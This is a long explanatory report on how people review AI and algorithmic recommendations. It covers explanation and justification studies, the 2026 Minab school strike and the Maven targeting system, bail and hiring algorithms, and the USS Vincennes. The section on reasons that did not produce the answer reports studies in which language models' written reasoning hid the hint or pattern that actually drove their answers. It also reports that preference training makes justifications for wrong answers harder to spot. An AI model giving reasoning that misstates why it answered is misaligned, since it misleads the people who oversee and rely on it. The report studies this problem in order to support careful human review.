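Which kind of help looks best depends on how often the AI is wrong. If only five answers in 100 were wrong and people behaved the same way, the explanation group would make about five mistakes. The full-article group would make about ten, mostly by rejecting right answers. A manager who counted mistakes would choose the explanations, although the explanation group would accept three of the five wrong answers and the full-article group only about one.

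The participants' trust was partly excusable, because the researchers told them that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. It is reasonable to accept the word of an independent checker, but the participants were mistaken in thinking they had one. The researchers had actually instructed that AI to justify the answer, though it sometimes argued against the answer anyway. The results may also overstate how useful all three kinds of help were, because the researchers left out articles for which people had not opened the help. On simple facts such as a location, the kind of help made no difference to accuracy. On lists and summaries, which draw on several parts of an article, people with the full text did better than people with explanations.

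#### Where an answer with sources can go wrong

A reviewer who reads the cited passage can still miss an error in the search or the source. In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways an answer with sources can fail. The answer may misreport the source, the search may have fetched the wrong source, or the source itself may be wrong. Suppose a tool says that a report places a rocket store at a certain address. Reading the report would reveal a misquotation and might reveal that the report concerns a different street, but it would not reveal that the report's informant lied.

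Lee and colleagues built a screen that shows the evidence before the answer and watched six people with training in food science use it. The participants traced some errors to the search or to the database behind it, but they had no way to notice a fact missing from both the evidence and their own knowledge.

### Written justifications

A language model can easily write a paragraph of reasoning for any answer. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) used a three-step method to measure whether such text helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones, a quality they call error verifiability.

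1. A reader judges each answer without the justification. This sorts the answers into four groups: right answers that the reader accepts, right answers that the reader doubts, wrong answers that the reader spots, and wrong answers that the reader accepts.
2. A reader then judges the same answers with the justification.
3. The researchers take the share of correct judgments in each group and average the four shares, giving each the same weight.

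A reader who accepts everything scores 100% in two groups and 0% in the other two, for an average of 50%. The average is the same even if the model is right nine times out of ten, though the reader would score 90% if the results weren't averaged by group.

In a small test, 19 students judged answers to competition mathematics problems. Their judgments were correct 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the written solution. Each figure rests on only about 150 judgments, so the drop could easily be due to chance, but the solutions clearly didn't help much.

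For the larger tests, the researchers used language models as readers, after finding that the models' judgments agreed moderately well with the students'. Across seven models and five sets of questions, the more accurate models tended to write justifications that were worse at exposing errors. Training on people's preferences between answers can contribute to this. In one small model, it lowered the score for wrong answers that readers were inclined to accept from 0.72 to 0.60. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such training makes every answer read more smoothly, which removes clues that might have revealed the wrong ones.

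Rewriting the justifications in numbered steps or simpler language did not reliably help, and neither did adding doubtful wording where the model was least sure. The models often had no sign that they were wrong, so the doubtful wording appeared in the wrong places. Two other methods gave modest gains, between 0.02 and 0.09 on a scale where chance is 0.5. For mathematics, the researchers compared a solution with several other attempts at the same problem and marked where they disagreed. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the ones it judged false. Both methods used information from outside the justification.

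In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people became more confident when they saw explanations, but not more accurate. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, reports similar experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations made participants more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling which were correct.

### Reasons that did not produce the answer

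An explanation can be easy to understand but wrong about the software. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes plausibility (whether an explanation makes sense to people) from faithfulness (whether it reflects how the model reached its answer).

A language model generates its explanation the same way it generates its answer, piece by piece. If the explanation comes after the answer, the answer is already fixed, and the model writes something that fits it. If the reasoning comes first, it can shape the answer, but so can other things in the input that the reasoning leaves out. In an extreme case, the experiment by Irons and colleagues, some answers were wrong because the researchers had asked a model for plausible mistakes. The model that wrote the explanations was not shown that request, so it could not have given the real reason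 for the errors.

Miles Turpin and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models example questions whose right option was always (A), then asked new ones. The models chose (A) more often, and their explanations for wrong answers did not mention the pattern. Newer models that reason at length before answering have the same fault. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic added hints to questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the answer. The written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1.

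More recent evidence is less one-sided. A 2026 paper by Harry Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations of themselves help predict how the models will behave. Zhu and colleagues, who cite the paper, add that this self-knowledge does not produce justifications that a reader can verify. Faithfulness is also difficult to measure, and part of Sun's thesis tests whether existing measures are reliable.

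Fok and Weld think faithfulness is largely irrelevant to a person deciding a single case. They are right about reasons that point to a fact in the world. If a tool cites a photograph and the photograph shows a launcher, the software's inner workings don't matter. But the reviewer with the ambulances wants to know whether the tool has already counted them, and only a faithful answer to that question is useful. A sentence such as "the medical vehicles were taken into account" could be made up. Running the tool again with the vehicles removed would be a better test than asking it.

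### Warnings about mistakes

Airlines, hospitals and employers now use chatbots to answer questions, and these sometimes invent facts. Many organisations add a line saying that the chatbot can make mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies relevant to whether people notice the invented facts. It distinguishes between suspecting an answer, checking it and acting on it, which most studies conflate. Most of the 18 measured only whether people acted on an answer, and few studies examine real organisations' chatbots.

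General warnings were the least effective. In a randomised trial with medical students, the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far they followed its diagnoses. Another study persuaded people to trust AI less as a source, but particular false statements by an AI influenced them as much as before. Specific descriptions of an AI's errors worked better. Ángel Cabrera and colleagues told people which kinds of case an AI got wrong, in tasks that included sorting satellite images, and people became better at catching its errors. A reviewer who knows that a tool often mistakes greenhouses for barracks, for example, knows when to check its output.

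A source helps catch errors only if someone reads it, so even an answer that is easy to check needs someone whose job is to check it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about refunds on bereavement fares, although the chatbot's answer linked to the page on the airline's website that gave the correct rule. Lawyers keep citing court cases invented by AI, although anyone can look up a case in minutes. By May 2026 a public database had recorded 1,434 legal cases involving material invented by AI.

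### Making reviewers answer first

The radiologists and the Colorado teams formed a view before they saw the machine's output. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, a step that interrupts automatic acceptance. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried three versions with 199 people, who had to replace the ingredient richest in carbohydrates in pictured meals. Some people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. Others had to click a button to see the suggestion, and the rest had to wait 30 seconds for it.

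Together, these designs reduced but did not eliminate the acceptance of wrong suggestions, compared with showing the suggestion and its explanation at once. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the designs helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than those who don't. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the designs also made people accept fewer right suggestions. A forced delay gives people time to think but no new information to think with.

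That may be why the method does not always transfer. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent, with recommendations from a biased AI. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias. Nobody can confirm future violence from a patient's file the way they can confirm by looking that a plate of food contains rice.

Answering first also records when the reviewer does not know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could decline to answer. Once they had access to AI advice, they almost never declined, although the advice was usually wrong, and their average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9. If a reviewer writes "cannot tell from this picture" before opening the score, there is at least a record that any later certainty came from the machine.

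### Models simple enough to read

Some researchers would avoid most of these problems by using only models that people can read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in 2019. She argued that a completely accurate explanation of a black box would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. She also disputed that unreadable models are always more accurate. A few rules about age, sex and earlier offences did about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts used, at predicting whether a defendant would be arrested again.

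In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One model was a set of readable rules, including one that gave patients with asthma a lower risk. Asthma patients in the records did die less often, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have sent home people in great danger. A neural network was more accurate on the same records and had probably learned the same pattern, but nobody could have seen it by reading the network. The researchers decided not to use the network on patients.

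Readable models may not improve individual decisions. Fok and Weld report that studies comparing readable models with explained black boxes found no significant difference in people's decisions. Bansal and colleagues summarise an experiment on property prices by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. On average, people alone were wrong by $331,000, people with the model's help by $232,000, and the model alone by $200,000, so the people who had help would have done better to copy the model. The same research found that seeing how a model works can make people overconfident.

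Some tasks also have no known readable model that works. A short list of rules can handle a defendant's age and record, but it can't find a launcher among the millions of pixels in a satellite picture. And a readable model given a wrong record still gives a wrong answer, though its reasoning is easier to read.

A readable model probably helps the people who approve it before use the most. They have weeks to find the asthma rule, while a reviewer may have minutes. The reviewer gains only certainty about what the model took into account. An organisation has little excuse for buying an unreadable model when a readable one is as accurate.

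### What to request and what to distrust

Besides a dated list of inputs, the known failure conditions and a way to rerun the tool with one fact changed, a reviewer, or whoever buys the tool, should request:

- the passage or image behind the answer, on the same screen and with the full document one click away;
- the strongest evidence against the answer as well as the evidence for it;
- a confidence figure that somebody has compared with results in cases of this kind.

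They should distrust:

- a justification by a model that was told to defend the answer, or that wrote it afterwards;
- length, fluency and statistics without a source;
- agreement between parts of a tool's output, which made people in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* follow the advice more often although it was no likelier to be right;
- a general notice that the tool can make mistakes;
- their own rise in confidence after reading an explanation, unless they can name the fact that caused it.

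## Tracing the data behind a target: the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. American military records still listed the building as a naval facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, although a wall had separated the school from the naval base for about ten years.

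The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon has not published its inquiry. The evidence comes mainly from satellite pictures and officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. Many articles repeat reports by Bloomberg and CNN, so articles that agree may rely on the same few sources.

Counts of the dead differ. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported 157 people killed, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* gives Amnesty International's count of 156, including 120 children, and Iranian state media's count of at least 168 children and 14 teachers. Human Rights Watch (2026) noted that in March, Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people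 had died. EconoTimes also cites a UN communication from July that gave 168 as the total number of dead, including adults. Somebody may have mistaken that total for the number of children and then added the teachers again, which would help explain why some reports give nearly 200 dead.

### From naval base to school

Satellite pictures from 2013 show the building and the base inside one compound. By 2016 a fence ran between them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News. A Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), dates the completion of the walls and entrances to 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch, and ground markings for games and assemblies. The school had also been online for years, as shown by a Reuters investigation published in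 The Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

At least one American analyst noticed the change. In 2019 the analyst entered remarks about it in a digital intelligence tool, Bloomberg reported in June (*U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The tool was not linked to the official database that the military uses to develop targets, so the remarks never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but none of them updated the database.

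The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on people entering information by hand. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, said that MIDB had long-standing deficiencies. The Pentagon is years late in replacing it with a more automated system called MARS. Under the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, MIDB is still the authoritative source for both target lists and no-strike lists, which name the places that forces must not attack. A school recorded in MIDB as a naval facility would presumably be missing from the no-strike list.

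Out-of-date entries are common. In the mid-2010s, some of the military's targeting data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. In 2017 intelligence staff began updating several thousand targets in North Korea with new satellite pictures and other intelligence, and the critical ones alone took more than a year. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises a CNN report that, before the Iran war, analysts updated mobile and higher-threat sites first and left many fixed ones for later. This order is sensible because a missile launcher may have moved since yesterday, but it lets errors build up among the sites that nobody expects to change.

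### The days before the strike

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System. Maven, made by the data company Palantir, brings together more than 150 kinds of input on one screen, including satellite imagery, radar and intercepted signals. It can suggest targets, rank them and recommend weapons.

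Staff once spent hours drawing up lists of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes, according to people involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven under its old label, and Maven included it among the targets recommended for the first day.

The target then went through what the military calls the kill chain, a series of reviews that usually involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. The New Indian Express, drawing on the Bloomberg investigation, reports that confidence in the military label stayed high throughout.

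Such a series of reviews protects people only if the reviewers have different evidence. Suppose five reviewers each have a 50% chance of catching a wrong label. If their chances are independent, all five will miss it about 3% of the time. If all five rely on the same database entry, and nothing in it looks odd, they are hardly better than one reviewer.

Some checks could have brought in new information. The targeting systems contained warnings that records on Iranian targets were old and needed checking. Three people told CNN that senior commanders approved strikes despite these warnings, and two of them said the reason was "expediency" (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

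The Pentagon also had specialists in civilian harm, who map the civilians around a target and suggest less dangerous ways to attack it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams by about 90%, and Central Command, which runs U.S. operations in the Middle East, went from ten such staff to one. None of them reviewed the Minab site. The Los Angeles Times attributes this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the team out of planning. Its reporters could not establish whether a review would have raised doubts about the site, but the school had a website that a team looking for civilians near the base could have found.

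Commanders can also order what the doctrine calls target vetting, in which officials review new imagery and any disagreement about what a site is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping this for the opening day of a war would be "unthinkable". Central Command did vet targets before the war, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* notes it is unclear whether the command used this optional process.

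Albergotti describes a final check in which people look over each target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they normally send the target to software that compares satellite pictures over time. But a new wall is hard to notice without that comparison, so reviewers who missed it had no reason to use the software.

### Was Maven at fault?

Many critics blamed AI in the first weeks, and some blamed Anthropic's language model Claude, which Maven used. In March officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and that it was probably a common kind of human error in war. Former military officials and people familiar with the bombing told Albergotti that a fixed site such as Minab would have come from a target list that people had compiled over decades, and that the military used AI mostly to identify unknown or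 moving targets. They believed that human analysts had either missed the changes at the site or failed to put them in the database.

Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because an internet search or a closer look at satellite pictures could have revealed the school. But the software would have to be set up to make those checks. If it took the site's label from the database, it would repeat that label, however capable it was.

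In September, the officials who spoke to Bloomberg attributed a larger role to Maven. They said some Central Command staff had relied on it too much and had expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. They added that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from what the contract states.

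These accounts mostly fit together. The analysts' failure to correct the database explains how the mistake arose, and the staff's misplaced trust in Maven may help explain why nobody caught it. Palantir could be right about its contract even if planners who had never read it expected a warning. If they did expect one, they made an omission error, as Skitka's students did.

The officials in Bloomberg's account did not say how many staff expected Maven to catch old data, or whether any of them handled the Minab target. Officials who stress the staff's reliance on software also draw attention away from the commanders who set the pace, and Palantir has a product to defend. CNN's report complicates the account, because staff would not have needed Maven to warn them if the databases already did. Perhaps the warnings didn't appear in Maven, or the people who saw them did not rely on it.

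David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, but a person's approval of the strike doesn't show that anybody checked the label. People also made the decisions when Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft.

The inquiry might answer some of these questions. An Air Force general from outside Central Command led it and submitted a report in April, which Central Command has held since. Cohen reported that by early July the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed review of imagery and intelligence that analysts almost always carry out after a notable strike. A US official said the inquiry was meant to replace this review, but Cohen's sources said both could have been done at the same time. Only a handful of officers could see what the people involved had told the investigators, although commanders were still choosing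 targets in Iran and might have learned from those accounts.

Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon planned to withhold the findings until after the November elections. The Pentagon still had not released them by 26 November, when O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) looked back on the campaign.

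### What a reviewer needed to see

A reviewer who opened the Minab file the day before the strike could have used the age of the entry, the date of the imagery and the 2019 remark.

Older entries deserve less trust. Suppose one in a hundred fixed military sites becomes civilian each year (an invented rate, and the true one may be much lower). A label that was certainly correct when an analyst wrote it would then have about a 95% chance of still being correct after five years and 90% after ten. If a strike requires a chance above 95%, as in the earlier example of the guard at the gate, a ten-year-old label is not enough unless somebody checks the site again.

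The New York Times found that targeting staff were using imagery that nobody had updated for seven years. That would date it to about 2019, when the walls and soccer pitch were already there, so it probably showed a school, unless it was too blurred. The label seems to have been older than the imagery, and somebody needed to look at the imagery again with the label in doubt.

The attack also struck a health clinic at the same base, but no image from 2019 could have revealed it, because it opened in 2025. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), an NPR report, describes satellite images that show a wall between the clinic and the base only from around 2024. A reviewer would have needed a recent image or the local news reports of the clinic's opening.

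The analyst's remark would have helped most because it pointed to the change itself, while a date shows only that a label may be wrong. A reviewer who saw the remark would have known what to look for and could have confirmed the change on the internet in minutes.

All of this is information about where the data came from, which an explanation of how Maven worked would not have supplied. The table shows what the Minab reviewer might have learned from different kinds of help, assuming that Maven ranked the site largely because of its label.

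| Help | What the reviewer would have learned |
|---|---|
| A confidence figure | The site almost certainly matched its label in the database |
| The factors that weighed most | It ranked high as an IRGC naval facility |
| A complete account of the model's workings | Exactly how the label led to the rank |
| A second run without the label | The rank depended on the label |
| The origin of the label | Nobody had confirmed it for many years |
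| Analysts' remarks on the site | Somebody had noticed changes there in 2019 |

The first three rows could all be accurate, and reading them would still have made a reviewer more confident in a wrong target. The label was already wrong when it went in, so the model could have processed it correctly. The second run is more useful because it shows which input to check, but the reviewer would still need the label's history to check it.

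Knowing where the data came from is not enough by itself either. If CNN's sources are right, senior commanders were warned that the records were old and went ahead. Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old, so many targets may have carried the same warning. A warning that appears on most targets does little to help a hurried commander choose which ones to check, and people soon get used to ignoring it.

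A rule would have been harder to ignore. For example, Central Command could have kept any target with an old entry off the list until a named person had looked for signs of civilian use. This is much less work than the full refresh that took over a year for North Korea. If each search took an hour, 25 analysts could check 1,000 targets in one working week. Finding a school's website is nearly enough to rule a target out, but the search would not replace other checks because finding nothing proves little. The searches would have taken time that the commanders felt they did not have, though the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target.

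### Checking the intelligence with more AI

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), summarising another Bloomberg report, reports that Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more publicly available intelligence and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Maven still does not add or remove targets by itself.

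Open-source intelligence may be the most valuable of these changes because it comes from outside the military's databases. Software that checks only those databases can find contradictory entries, but not a mistake they all share. In June, Bloomberg reported that some targeting experts wanted automatic checks against public sites such as Google Maps, with a person looking into any mismatch. Such a check might well have caught the error at Minab. But an enemy could exploit it by creating a website for a fake school inside a barracks, so a person needs to investigate each mismatch before removing a target from the list.

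The new checks could also make reviewers less careful. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old data even before it could. Now that it can, that expectation is more reasonable, and more of them will have it.

An invented example shows when that matters. Suppose 1,000 proposed targets include 10 that have become civilian, and hurried reviewers without the new check catch 3 of them. The check catches 8 and wrongly flags about 50 of the other 990. Even if reviewers examine only these 58 targets closely and ignore the rest, 2 mistakes get through instead of 7. But if commanders use the time saved to approve 4,000 targets in the same period, and the proportion of mistakes stays the same, 8 get through, one more than before the check existed.

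That is a real possibility with Maven, since armies have so far used such systems mainly to find more targets. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

There is little evidence yet of how well the new checks work. One person familiar with them told Bloomberg that they had already caught some anomalies, but gave no figures for false alarms or missed mistakes. Some defence officials privately warn that another strike like Minab is still likely, according to *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, 72news.ru's Russian summary of the same Bloomberg report. Earlier experience is not encouraging either. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early military AI reduced harm to civilians in Somalia.

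Maven also cannot correct the authoritative database. If it flags a school that the database lists as a barracks, somebody still has to change the entry, and until then anyone planning strikes from the database will see a barracks. The database listed the Minab site as a naval facility for almost seven years after an analyst noticed that the site had changed.

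## Deciding whether to overrule the machine

A reviewer who had seen the analyst's 2019 remark about Minab would have had good reason to overrule the recommendation to strike. Most reviewers who overrule a machine have weaker grounds. Researchers who studied judges and hiring managers found that overruling a tool's advice usually made the results worse.

### Experts against formulas

Paul Meehl, who came up with the broken-leg example, also made the best-known case against overruling a formula's predictions. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), he collected some 20 studies in which experts and a simple statistical rule had predicted the same things, such as which prisoners would break parole. In nearly all of them, the rule did at least as well as the experts. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported the same pattern across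 nearly 100 studies.

William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies from medicine and psychology in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). Formulas were clearly more accurate in 63 of them, experts were clearly more accurate in 8, and the two were about equally accurate in the other 65. Formulas had an advantage even when the experts were experienced, and the advantage was larger when the experts had interview material.

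Dawes and colleagues also describe a study in which clinicians looked at test results for signs of progressive brain disease. A statistical rule identified 83% of the cases correctly, while inexperienced clinicians identified 63% and experienced ones 58%. When other clinicians saw the rule's answer and could depart from it, the inexperienced ones got 68% right and the experienced ones 75%. Seeing the rule's answer helped both groups, but they would have done better by always following it.

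Part of the reason is that a formula gives the same answer to the same facts every time, while a person's answer shifts with tiredness, mood and the last case they saw. The formula's weights also come from cases with known outcomes, and many experts never learn how their cases ended. But these comparisons mostly assume that the formula received correct facts about each case, and Maven did not receive correct facts at Minab.

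### Judges and hiring managers

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, 2023) studied bail judges in a large American city. The judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and by law they may consider only the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A tool scored each defendant and recommended release or detention. The judges released 54% of the people it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

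It is hard to tell whether judges were right to overrule the machine. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so nobody sees what would have happened if the judge had released that person. The researchers got round this by using the court's almost random assignment of cases to judges. Some judges released nearly everybody below a given score, and the outcomes of their cases show roughly how such defendants behave when free.

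The other difficulty is that a judge who accepts the tool's risk estimates may still overrule it because she is stricter than the people who set its threshold. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the 80% with the lowest risk scores had been released instead. Under this comparison, a judge could do better or worse than the tool only by being better or worse at telling high-risk defendants from low-risk ones, not by being stricter or more lenient.

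About 90% of the 62 judges did worse than the tool. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by picking people at random, though that figure has a wide margin of error. Overall, the judges' choices raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, to about 16%.

The other 10% of judges beat the tool. They were no more experienced than their colleagues and overruled it about as often, for defendants who looked much the same on paper. They differed in how they used facts that the tool did not count. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the worse ones put more weight on demographic facts such as race. The worse judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and they detained more low-risk people after hearing that another defendant had been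 arrested for a violent crime while on release.

The judges' paperwork listed every factor the tool used, along with facts it did not use. Most of the judges did worse even with this information, which the reviewer with the ambulances lacks. Knowing what a tool left out helps only if the reviewer can also tell whether the missing fact matters. It is obvious that ambulances matter, but judges can easily persuade themselves that an address matters when it does not.

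Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs like those in call centres. Half the workers left within about 99 days, so the firms wanted people who would stay. They introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, from best to worst, and workers then stayed about 25% longer. Managers could still make exceptions by hiring a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one. But managers whose rate of exceptions was one standard deviation above average got workers who left about 6% sooner.

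Some managers may have had good reasons that the test missed. To check, the researchers looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens and yellows who had waited behind a red stayed 12% to 14% longer than the red hired before them. Greens who had waited behind a yellow stayed about 4% longer, a difference that could be due to chance. The people hired as exceptions did not make up for leaving early by working faster.

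The researchers could not see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been cases where the green applicant turned down an offer. They also warn that managers' judgment may be worth more in skilled jobs. Neither study measured how well people can correct for plain errors in the data, which the Allegheny hotline staff did well when scores were wrong.

### When more mistakes do less harm

Most comparisons of experts with formulas count all mistakes equally, but in a decision to kill, some mistakes do more damage than others. Suppose a tool recommends 100 strikes and is right about 90 of them. A reviewer overrules 20, catching 6 of the 10 errors and rejecting 14 sound targets. The 14 rejections and the 4 errors let through make 18 mistakes, so accuracy falls from 90% to 82%.

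Suppose a missed target does 1 unit of harm and a wrongful strike does 19. If the commander always follows the tool, 10 wrongful strikes do 190 units of harm. With the reviewer, 4 wrongful strikes do 76 units and 14 missed targets do 14, for a total of 90. The reviewer more than halves the harm, although the number of mistakes nearly doubles.

The general rule uses the chance p that the target is genuine, the harm B of wrongly holding back, and the harm C of wrongly acting.

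1. Striking does harm only if the target is not genuine, so its expected harm is (1 − p) × C.
2. Holding back does harm only if the target is genuine, so its expected harm is p × B.
3. Striking is better when (1 − p) × C is less than p × B. Rearranged, that means p must be greater than C ÷ (B + C).

If B is 1 and C is 19, the chance must be above 19 ÷ 20, or 95%. This is the radiologists' odds rule written as a probability.

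The rule also shows that the reviewer achieved less than it seems. The tool is right only 90% of the time, so given the harms involved, nobody should strike on its recommendation alone. If the commander refused all 100 recommendations, the 90 missed targets would amount to 90 units of harm, the same as with the reviewer. Of the 80 strikes the reviewer approved, 76 (95%) were right, and at that rate striking and holding back are equally good.

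A reviewer who overruled 20 recommendations at random would still reduce the harm on average, from 190 units to 170 (8 wrongful strikes and 18 missed targets). So a drop in harm does not prove that a reviewer can tell good targets from bad ones. A reviewer's refusals should be compared with the same number chosen at random, for the same reason that Angelova and colleagues compared judges with the tool at equal release rates. The reviewer in the example does much better than chance, with 90 units of harm against 170.

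How useful the reviewer is depends on the ratio of the two harms.

| Harm of a wrongful strike, if a missed target counts as 1 | Follow the tool every time | Reviewer overrules 20 | Refuse every strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 18 | 90 |
| 5 | 50 | 34 | 90 |
| 19 | 190 | 90 | 90 |
| 30 | 300 | 134 | 90 |

If a wrongful strike and a missed target are equally bad, this reviewer makes things worse, and the case against overruling stands. The reviewer is the best choice when a wrongful strike is between about 2.3 and 19 times as bad as a missed target. If it is more than 19 times as bad, the army should stop treating the tool's judgment and this reviewer's approval as enough to strike. A better reviewer could change that. One who caught 8 errors with the same 20 refusals would reduce the harm in the third row to 50.

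#### Who sets the costs

People will disagree about how many missed targets are as bad as killing one family, and no measurement can settle it. But anyone who approves strikes at a 90% chance of having the right target is implicitly judging a wrongful strike to be at most 9 times as bad as a missed target. Writing that number down at least lets others object to it.

The harm from holding back is easier to think about, and people often overstate it. Refusing to strike a fixed building today usually means striking it tomorrow, after another look. If the delay does only a tenth as much harm as losing the target for good, B falls from 1 to 0.1 and the required chance rises from 95% to about 99.5%. This reasoning applies to the Minab school, which had stood in the same place for years, but not to a missile launcher that will drive away in ten minutes.

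Reviewers also face personal consequences for their decisions, which can push them away from the right one. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because a judge who followed the advice can point to it if the release goes badly.

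Public attention has a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges who faced re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They went back to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed. An officer who expects blame for a missed target but not for a wrongful strike that the software recommended will approve too many strikes, however the army officially weighs the two errors.

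### USS Vincennes

The American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The official inquiry, the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), does not support Kahn and colleagues' account that the ship's combat system, Aegis, had correctly identified the airliner. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his comments on the inquiry that Aegis was never meant to identify types of aircraft. The crew decided what the aircraft was, and their reports contradicted the measurements Aegis supplied.

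| | What crew members reported | What Aegis recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | A military code that Iranian F-14 fighters used | Only a civilian code |
| Height shortly before firing | About 7,800 feet and falling | Above 12,000 feet and rising |
| Speed | About 445 knots | About 380 knots |

The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian speedboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from an airfield that military aircraft also used. An operator's separate device picked up the military code once. Investigators think the code came from an aircraft on the ground, because the operator had left the device aimed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. Another crew member remembered querying the airliner again and getting only the civilian code. By then the word "F-14" had spread through the control room, and someone had added it to the aircraft's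 symbol on the large display.

One officer saw the aircraft slowly climbing, jumped up and told the captain that it might be a commercial flight. The captain raised his hand to acknowledge this. In the final minute or so, a petty officer began calling out that the aircraft was descending. The captain's chief air defence adviser passed this on without looking at the console in front of him, which would have shown the height increasing. He later testified that he "had no reason to doubt" the men who gave him the reports.

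The investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data. Their superiors disagreed about how much the false report of descent mattered. General George Crist, head of Central Command, thought it might have been decisive. Crowe doubted that, since the aircraft was still heading for the ship, had ignored repeated warnings, and could have attacked from its true height. An attacker could also have sent a civilian code. So correct data would have been evidence that the aircraft was an airliner, but not proof.

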